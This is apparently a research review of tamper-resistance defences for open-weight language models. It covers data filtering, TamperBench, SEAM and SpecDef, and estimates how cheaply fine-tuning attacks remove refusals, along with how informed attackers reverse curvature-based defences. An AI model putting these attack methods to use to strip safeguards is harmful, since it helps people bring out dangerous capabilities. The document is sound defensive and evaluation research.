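The Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack at about $200, without showing how it arrives at the figure. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, get about $50 and show their working. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four runs:

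17 hours × 2 chips = 34 chip-hours for four runs

one run that retrains every weight ≈ 10 chip-hours

10 chip-hours × $5 = $50

The four runs averaged 8.5 chip-hours. Two of them trained only a small add-on, which usually takes less compute, so 10 chip-hours is a reasonable figure for a full run.

At the same price, all 34 chip-hours would cost $170. The essay's $200 therefore fits the whole set of four runs, or a reading in which the 17 hours belong to a single run. The pretraining figures give a way to check which reading is right. Pretraining took 15,632 chip-hours for 550 billion tokens, on H100s, which compute about as fast as H200s. At that speed, 305 million tokens would take

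15,632 × (305 million ÷ 550 billion) ≈ 8.7 chip-hours.

So $50 is a reasonable estimate for one run and $200 for four. Priced the same way, the attacks that broke TAR cost about $2 to $10 a run, not $7 to $40.

Neither figure is strictly the cost of circumvention, because 10,000 steps is when the attack ended, not a measured point of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted the attack up to that point, whereas Maiwald and colleagues assume the same run was long enough to restore the lost performance. The true cost is higher than $50 if the models had not fully caught up with the unfiltered one by then, and lower if they caught up earlier. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the computing would cost only $500.

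Pretraining the model took about 1,600 times as many chip-hours as one attack. Filtering was the best method anyone had tested, but it falls three orders of magnitude short of the standard that removing a safeguard should take about as much effort as training a new model. Running the two-stage filter also took more computing than undoing its effect.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing, since anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly do it for several thousand. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and from this they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, along with a lot of expert time. Maiwald and colleagues' $50 figure likewise applies only if the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

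The $200,000 is only a rough guide, because it also paid for exam questions and for subjects other than biology, and the biology papers had already been published. Hazardous text would be harder to collect and judge, but only one group has to do it and publish the result. Someone with the expertise to assemble and check a library on biological weapons also has less need of a model trained on it. The data requirement probably does most to hold back people who have computing skills but no biology, and they may well be the people such a model would help most. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

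### Where filtering doesn't help

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. With the help of another language model, they wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Many AI systems can now search the web and read what they find, so this is a realistic way around the filter.

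O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little in such cases, because the person could have run the same search. That is true for a single fact in a single abstract. The argument is weaker for a model that can read hundreds of papers, compare them and explain them to a beginner, who may lack the knowledge needed to understand the papers alone.

Circuit breaking covers some of this gap. It interferes with how the model handles text on the forbidden subject, wherever the text comes from, so the protected models did badly even when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with both defences were also more resistant to prompts that contained worked examples. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text beat every defence the team tried, alone or in combination.

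Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models to be safe from the start of pretraining, partly by filtering out harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one of these models, with 1.7 billion weights, and an unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and much easier to push into bad behaviour with a prompt full of examples of it.

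Their explanation is that rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, doesn't depend on precise information. A model can learn such behaviour from a few examples, and may even need some exposure to it to recognise and avoid it. Knowledge of a particular laboratory technique, by contrast, comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them lacks that knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence about behaviour comes from small models. If it is right, filtering can protect against harms that depend on scarce facts but does little to prevent abusive or manipulative text.

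The biology tests measure only factual recall, which is some way from causing real harm. The filter also matched the test unusually well, because the team built the blocklist from the same collection of papers used to write the WMDP questions. A developer working on real threats has to guess which knowledge matters, and anything the developer misses stays in the model.

### Anthropic's experiment

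In the same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own filtering experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained pairs of models, one with the flagged text and one without.

Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because guessing would score 25 per cent, and the drop of 2.9 points is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. The filtered model showed no significant loss on the other tests, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose.

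The experiment also showed that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. A large model with written instructions did best at classifying artificial test documents, but when the team used it as a second check on the flagged documents, the resulting filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge at all. Harm may be too subtle to define in a short set of instructions. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered models, so their experiment supports the claim that filtering can be selective but does not test whether the effect survives tampering.

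### OpenAI's worst-case test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* named curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. The other was an audit with full access to the weights, which should include fine-tuning the model for harm to see how dangerous it can become. OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025.

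Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with good technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to modify a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. They first trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cyberattacks.

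They compared the results with two standards. The first was OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk in biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, to fall below that threshold. The second was how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with open-weight models from other developers.

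In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model still scored below o3, and without hints neither could complete any of the simulated attacks on a computer network.

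In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues asked how long a safeguard lasts, whereas Wallace and colleagues, in OpenAI's test, assumed that it would not last and asked how much harm the model could do without it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI released the model partly because of these findings.

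This is a sounder basis for a release than the unmodified model's refusal rate, which developers of open models had usually reported. It also accounts for the attacker moving second better than most tests do, because the attack was strong and well funded. But it can't rule out a stronger attack. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have raised the scores, including more varied data and better software around the model. Attackers could also apply later improvements in tools and data to the same gpt-oss weights.

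The relative comparison can either overstate or understate risk. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other companies' models, so they probably understated how dangerous those already were, which makes gpt-oss look worse. But if every developer argues that its model is only slightly ahead of the last one, open-weight models can reach a dangerous level through a series of releases that each look harmless. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

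The test provides almost no evidence that any safeguard on gpt-oss works. The refusals failed completely. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the cut's effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no substantial effect.

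That doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained on half as many documents containing a fact may still learn it, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every relevant document they could find. It remains unknown how well OpenAI's removal of the most hazardous documents would hold up against an attacker who put that material back. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, but they mention it as one way an attacker might get further than they did.

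In cybersecurity, they found that the model failed mostly because of poor general working habits, such as giving up too early or mismanaging its time, rather than ignorance of the field. Filtering the training data is unlikely to help here, because the abilities that would make such a model dangerous are ones every developer is trying to improve.

OpenAI's approach also stops working once a model is dangerous enough to fail the test. In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology as a precaution. If gpt-oss had been that capable, the company would have had to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. They called for new methods to stop users from training a model towards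 particular tasks, and gave earlier proposals such as TAR and self-destructing models as examples.

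## Early 2026: many defences put through the same stronger tests

When Wallace and colleagues called for safeguards that survive fine-tuning, researchers had already proposed dozens. It was hard to tell which worked best, because each team had chosen its own attacks and its own tests of harm and general ability. Hossain and colleagues compared four well-known defences on three common safety tests, and found that no two of the four teams had used the same test.

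Developers also reported far better results than other teams could obtain. Papers on tampering defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods resist only several hundred when another team attacks them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the same figure for unlearning methods.

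### One set of attacks for 21 models

In February 2026 Hossain and colleagues published TamperBench, with results for 21 models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five of the 21 were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each released by the defence's own developers. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on every model. Six fine-tune the model on harmful text, two fine-tune it on harmless text, as an honest user might, and one disturbs the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

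Each fine-tuning attack had forty tries at each model. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The team then took the most harmful result within the 10 per cent limit on lost ability. A model's worst case is therefore

H_max(θ) = the largest H(θ′) over all attacks and settings with U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 · U(θ)

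where θ′ stands for the weights after tampering, H for average harmfulness and U for the score on MMLU-Pro.

All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning each averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so a defence that blocked only the strongest would leave an attacker with others that work almost as well.

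The scores combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers, which makes some models look safer than they are. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the largest 0.84, but they refused about equally often. The smallest model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect. After tampering, the Qwen3 models with additional training after pretraining were somewhat less harmful than the base models, but the Llama models with such training were more harmful, apparently because they had become better at answering questions in general.

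### The price of TAR's resistance

TAR did best among the five protected models, lowering the worst case from 0.88 for the undefended model to about 0.76. Averaged over the harmful attacks, the TAR model refused 38 per cent of requests, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended one, so training against simulated attacks had made refusal somewhat more durable.

But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and roughly 0.10 for guessing. Some of the loss was due to formatting, since the model gave no letter in 22 per cent of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the answers more leniently, the score rose only to 0.24.

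The 10 per cent rule doesn't count this loss, because it compares the attacked model with the protected model, not with the original. An attacker who broke TAR would have a compliant model that was much worse at answering questions than ordinary Llama 3. That gives some protection, but honest users would also get a worse model.

CRL trains a model to represent harmful requests so similarly that it can't answer them in detail. The defended model kept its general ability, but under harmful attacks it averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model. CRL did help a little against accidental loss of safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the defended model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

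Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves into each of three 8-billion-weight models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

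When other researchers test a defence, it can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. This probably happened with CTRL, which rewrites training data, because Hossain and colleagues saw the same collapse in ability when they trained on the same data without the rewriting. They also found no benefit from RSN-Tune in their checks, but the original developers' code gave no benefit either. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) independently supports TamperBench's findings, reporting that ten earlier defences failed against ordinary fine-tuning once the attackers varied its settings.

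### The attackers that Booster would stop

Developers designed several of these defences to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples, and tuned two defences to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama base model, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A simplified version of TAR cut the score on another Llama model from 0.39 to 0.22.

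This would mostly stop people who don't fully control the training, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing that a few are harmful. It would also apply to a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service who tries to slip harmful examples past the provider, which keeps the weights, screens the data and can limit the length of training. But developers of open-weight models have to worry most about people who download the weights, because they can train on nothing but harmful examples for as long as they like. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned models scored at least 0.82.

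### Fifteen defences, four formulas

These defences work in very different ways, so their similar failures are a little surprising. In May, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *A Few Steps Further*. They examined fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them by what the developer wants to happen when someone fine-tunes the model for harmful use.

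Twelve of the fifteen defences rely on "anchoring", which is meant to keep the model from learning to help with harmful requests. The other three rely on self-destruction. They let the model become compliant but are designed to make it lose its general abilities in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker. The self-destructing models that Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 count as anchoring despite their name, because they were only meant to learn harmful tasks slowly.

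All fifteen defences build on an ordinary safety-training loss, L_align. It is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. The defences differ in how they represent the future attacker, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce the differences to four templates. The first protects the model against small disturbances:

L₁(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

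Here δ is a change to the weights or activations, Δ is the set of changes that the developer prepares for, and L_c is the loss on harmless tasks. Training searches Δ for the worst change and adjusts the weights until the model behaves well even after that change. Vaccine applies these changes to the activations, while VAA applies them to the weights and puts extra emphasis on the safety examples that the model forgets most easily.

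The second template tries to remove harmful information:

L₂(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the activations when the model processes harmful text. RepNoise fits this formula, with its noise term as R_purge.

The third template contains a simulated attack:

L₃(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the result of a simulated attack on θ

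TAR simulates 64 steps, and Booster simulates only one. Booster's penalty R is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′). For a small step, this drop is roughly proportional to how steeply L_h slopes at θ. Booster therefore moves the model to a point where the harmful loss is almost flat, so an attacker's first steps barely lower it. CTRAP uses a simulated step to make the model self-destruct. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, explains that CTRAP trains the attacked model to answer even harmless requests by repeating a single token.

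The last template has no simulated attacker. It adds a term that ties progress on harmful text to a loss of ability on harmless text:

L₄(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SDD's training data pairs harmful requests with fluent answers about something else, in the hope that training the model to stop giving those answers will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each template protects the model only under limited conditions, such as while its weights stay near the released ones or for the length of the simulated attack. After release, nothing keeps the model within those conditions, so an attacker who keeps training it will eventually move it outside them. This plausibly explains why the fifteen defences are fragile, but it doesn't prove that no defence of these kinds could last.

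### SEAM: a model meant to ruin itself

SEAM is the most direct attempt to make a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) observe in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that earlier defences slow this fine-tuning, but each step still moves the model towards the attacker's goal. SEAM is meant to make each step damage the model instead.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let g_b be the gradient of the loss on harmless answers. An attacker moves the weights a small distance η against g_a. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on harmless answers by

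ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g_a · g_b is positive, and the model gets better at both tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless ones. SEAM trains the model towards this second situation by minimising the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they are opposed:

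L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + β cos(g_a, g_b)

L_unlearn pushes the model away from harmful answers before release, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and those steps do more damage. L_refuse trains the model to refuse and keeps it stable during this process.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama-2-7B with harmful fine-tuning at five strengths. The table gives their averages over 20 runs, in per cent. They scored harmfulness with a different grader from TamperBench's and measured ability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests.

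| Strength of attack | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's ability by less than one point. Under the weaker attacks, the model kept refusing harmful requests. Under the two strongest, its ability fell to about the level of guessing, and sample answers were common words and punctuation marks in no order. Wang and colleagues also trained for up to 50,000 steps, and harmfulness never rose above 10 per cent.

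They counted an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeded 10 per cent while ability stayed above 30 per cent, and reported no successes in their main set of attacks. By the same standard, a few attacks in their additional tests succeeded, including attacks on two Llama 3 models and one that used kinds of harm not covered in SEAM's training. The highest harmfulness among these was only 17.5 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for the unprotected version of that model. SEAM also lowered the ability of Llama 3 8B by six points before any attack, a much larger drop than on Llama 2.

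Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a ruined model. Using fifty times the computing of the original attack, they raised its ability from 24.5 to at most 25.8 per cent. They take this as a sign that recovery is impractical, but an attacker can instead return to the original download and try different settings, which takes one more run. Self-destruction therefore protects a model only if no practical attack produces a version that is both compliant and capable. Testing this takes a wide search over attacks, like the one in TamperBench, where SDD gave almost no protection. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to SEAM, but they left for future work attacks that pursue a particular harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

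Some defended models, including self-destructive ones, also failed without any retraining, as both Wang and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found.

### The same attack, continued

Zloczower and colleagues tested their explanation by changing only how long an attacker trains. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method adapted to refusals) to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. SEAM was not among the six. They attacked each protected model at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps), and they measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during the run.

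This is a small budget. The examples were at most 512 tokens long, so a run covered no more than 14 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations for a model with 8 billion weights. At the price behind Maiwald and colleagues' $50 estimate, the run would cost less than $3.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The mean rise was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 is too small to show that a safeguard broke, so the comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest attack, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528. These scores are lower than TamperBench's partly because the team used different questions and a different version of the grader, so the two sets aren't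 directly comparable.

Most of the defences didn't delay the harm much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the unprotected model. The attacks also didn't always make the model less capable. Under the strongest attack, Llama 2 protected with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness, while its ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any attack strength. However, VAA had lowered Zephyr's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and the strongest attack lowered it further to 0.378. VAA may have worked here partly because it had weakened the model. On Llama 3.1, the protected model ended about as harmful as the unprotected one under the strongest attack.

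In other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. For Qwen3 defended with VAA, harmfulness under the strongest attack peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. This looks like a failed attack, even though the run counts among the 72 rises. The attack on Zephyr defended with CTRAP came closer to succeeding. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but this model kept most of its ability.

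Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once. They measured ability with 600 multiple-choice questions, which they had also used to choose settings for four of the defences. Testing with three passes through the data also doesn't show whether VAA's version of Zephyr would survive a longer attack. But the defences that failed did so against one of the simplest attacks available.

### Small models and restored willingness

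Nearly all these results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the best open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter search on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, and reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93. Neither model had an added defence, so these scores show only that large models need one too. Researchers have since begun to test defences on larger models. *Fool's Gold* (2026) uses models with 9 to 122 billion weights to test a defence designed to deceive the attacker.

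The tests also leave out many ways of changing a model. Tse and colleagues want developers to check whether safeguards survive compressing the model, merging it with another and training a new model on its answers, as well as fine-tuning. They report that current ready-made safeguards typically fail across this range.

A more important limit is that TamperBench and the continued-training experiment both test refusals. An attacker can undo refusals without teaching the model anything new, which helps explain why a few dollars of computing is enough. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, which may still be wrong, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon.

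Hossain and colleagues chose not to test models that lack dangerous knowledge, although their toolkit can. Their results therefore aren't evidence against pretraining data filtering, which in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning by an attacker who had to teach the model the missing biology.

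## 2026: what has been proved about the limits of resistance

In 2026 researchers proved some results about the limits of resistance, for restricted classes of defences and attackers. Some show that every defence of a certain kind can be bypassed with little effort, and others guarantee that a particular defence holds against every attacker with a given budget. Experiments can't replace such proofs, because finding fifteen defences fragile doesn't show that a sixteenth must be fragile too. The methods so far may have been poor, or there may be a reason why no method can work, and a proof could settle which, while further failed experiments can't.

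### Curvature and the speed of training

Most of the defences described so far try to slow harmful fine-tuning. In February 2026, a team from Dalhousie University and the Vector Institute examined how much this approach can achieve in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*.

The argument starts from a standard fact about optimisation. Each training step follows the slope of the loss at the current weights. Curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the weights move, and it is described by a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step overshoots the low point and lands somewhere worse. If C is the largest curvature encountered during training, plain gradient descent is stable only with a step size below 2/C. High curvature therefore forces training to take smaller steps, and more of them.

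For the fastest method that uses only slopes, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

N = √(2C · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

where θ₀ stands for the released weights and θ* for the best weights for the attacker's task. If the distance between them is 1 and ε is 0.01, a curvature of 1 gives 14 steps and a curvature of one million gives about 14,000. The formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss. The team also gives a bound for losses of other shapes, and it too grows with C.

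A defender could instead try to increase the distance to θ*, or to trap training in a bad local minimum. The team argues that neither works, so the defender is left with curvature. Pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks, and methods that tried to push them away have failed. Bad minima are rare in large networks, and finding one is computationally intractable.

### Two matrices with the same product

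A network's layers multiply their input by matrices of weights. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. If a matrix has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the diagonal numbers are its singular values.

Take a model made of two such matrices, W₁ and W₂, each with diagonal (1, 1). Their product has diagonal (1, 1), so the model returns its input unchanged. Now replace them with

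W₁ = diag(100, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.01, 1)

The product is the same, so testing the model's answers could not distinguish the two versions. Suppose someone trains both versions to double their input, changing only the diagonal numbers. In the original, the largest curvature during training is 4, and with a step size of 1/4 the outputs come within 1 per cent of the target in three steps. In the rewritten version, the largest curvature is about 10,000, because any change to the 0.01 is multiplied by 100 in the output. The step size therefore has to shrink to about 1/10,000, and the second diagonal entry, which the rewrite left unchanged, now needs about 11,500 steps to get that close.

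The SpecDef method, which the team proposes in the same paper, does this to a language model. It rests on a theorem that the largest curvature of the loss is at least

σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

B is one of the model's weight matrices, and σ₁(B) is its largest singular value. A and C are the other matrices that multiply B in the relevant part of the Hessian, and the cosines measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. Unless they line up very badly, multiplying σ₁(B) by a million raises this lower bound on the curvature by the same factor.

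SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a chosen number and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. It needs no training. On gpt-oss-20b, modifying ten layers took under 15 seconds.

### How well SpecDef works

The team applied SpecDef to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already undergone unlearning. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on the WMDP biology questions above 60 per cent in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the step size. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run, at every step size tested, broke down within about ten steps, leaving a model with at least twice its original perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and almost no knowledge of the subject.

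Training steps large enough to matter wreck the model, and much smaller ones are lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so the attacker can't succeed just by training for longer, as the formula for N might suggest. The team also tried three training methods designed to cope with high curvature. The best of them did about as well as ordinary training, and all three failed once the multiplier was large enough. The model's scores on general tests changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

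Too small a multiplier can help the attacker. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the number of steps needed to reach the target score from 580 to about 16 in one setting, although at least one run in that setting broke down. With a multiplier of 10,000, all the runs broke down.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and it can make the model much larger. Modifying every layer of a model with 360 million weights increased the total to 876 million.

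### The linear-cost limit

These results concern people who fine-tune the weights as downloaded. The team then proved two theorems for an attacker who understands the defence.

They assume bounded input data and nonlinear parts whose slopes and curvatures stay within fixed limits, which is roughly true of standard networks. Under these assumptions, a defender who wants to raise curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs alone, can do so only through the weight matrices. The second theorem gives the price of undoing this. If a network has n layers and its largest singular value is σ, an attacker can obtain an equivalent network whose largest singular value is at most

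σ^(1/m)

by adding at most (m − 1) · n layers. The attacker's network then has up to m times as many layers and computes the same outputs.

This favors the attacker, because the singular value they can overcome grows exponentially with m, while the work required grows only in proportion to m. Suppose training works normally once the largest singular value is down to 100. If the defender has raised it to a million, the attacker needs m = 3. Squaring that to a trillion only raises the required m to 6.

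On the model with 360 million weights, restoring normal training required about four times as many weights for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for a million and ten times for ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Fine-tuning runs that break safeguards often cost a few dollars, so most people could afford them even if the cost rose tenfold. The real cost may be even lower because SpecDef, as its team acknowledges, doesn't hide its changes. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, observe that an informed attacker can detect and reverse such known rewritings at negligible cost.

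Defences that work by raising curvature therefore face a barrier in principle. The SpecDef team also concludes that the limit applies to any method that maximises training time. That wider claim depends on their argument against the other two routes, distance and bad minima, and they support that argument with earlier research rather than their own proof. They prove the theorems for simple feed-forward networks and extend them to other architectures under further technical assumptions.

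High curvature isn't enough to slow even an attacker who fine-tunes the weights as they are. In the two-matrix example, the sharply curved entry reaches its target in a single step, and only the other entry is slow. The usual argument for curvature-based defences relies on an upper limit on the loss that remains after a given number of steps, but *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that the loss may fall fast even if that limit falls slowly.

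The paper therefore adds a lower limit. Let κ be the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For very small steps, the loss still to be removed after t steps is at least

(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (the loss to be removed at the start) − (a weighted sum of squared slopes along the way)

With κ = 10,000, the first term is still about 90 per cent of the starting value after 1,000 steps. But steep slopes make the second term large, and the bound then gives no guarantee. A defender therefore needs both a high condition number and a plateau, where the harmful loss is nearly flat. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the defender can keep the slopes small along the whole path, but a real defender controls only the starting point. It also covers only plain gradient descent, so it does not show that a defender can overcome the linear-cost limit.

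### Removing information is not enough

Filtering and unlearning seem to offer a different kind of protection, because an attacker has to restore the missing information whatever the curvature of the loss. In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SpecDef, asked whether this idea could provide a guarantee.

Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the released weights and a collection of harmful data. This is zero if the developer removes the whole collection before training. For unlearning, it is the mutual information between the model's internal representation of a question and the correct answer. If this is zero, no method of reading the representation can do better than guessing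 from how common each answer is.

Neither quantity guarantees slow recovery, as a model with a single weight shows. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer be X itself. The model outputs aX, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It outputs 0 whatever the input, so its output contains no information about the answer. The attacker's loss is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

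At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, where the loss is zero. If the developer never trained a on harmful data, the weights contain no information about that data either. So both measures are zero and recovery takes one step. Any guaranteed minimum number of steps based only on these measures must hold for this model, so it can't be more than one.

Recovery time depends on how the output responds to changes in the weights, which mutual information at release doesn't measure. A slightly larger example shows this. Let the output be abX. Releasing the model with a = 0 and b = 1, or with both at 0, gives the same output and zero mutual information. Gradient descent solves the task in one step from the first starting point but never moves from the second, where both slopes are zero. A small change to the weights would be enough to start it moving.

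The order of training also affects how long recovery takes. Rosati and colleagues describe a one-weight model trained on one harmful example and many safe ones. Each later safe example shrinks the harmful one's effect on the output, but the sign of the weight still reveals the harmful label exactly. This information is the same wherever the harmful example comes in the sequence, but recovery takes longer if it came early. The difference can be tiny. With step sizes of 0.1 and a target loss of 0.01, recovery takes 18 steps if the harmful example came last and 19 if fifty safe examples followed it.

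### From one weight to 6.9 billion

The one-weight model is easy to attack because its input already contains the answer, so the attacker has to set only one number. Someone attacking a filtered language model has to supply thousands of separate facts about pathogens, and the proof gives no estimate of how long that takes. The proof rules out a guarantee of resistance based on information alone, which is a much weaker result than showing that filtering doesn't help.

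Rosati and colleagues also experimented on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They slowed the unfiltered model by rewriting its weights in an equivalent form, and sped up the filtered one in a similar way. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, after 293 steps.

| Model | Biology questions used in the attack | Other biology questions |
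|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3 | 54.0 |

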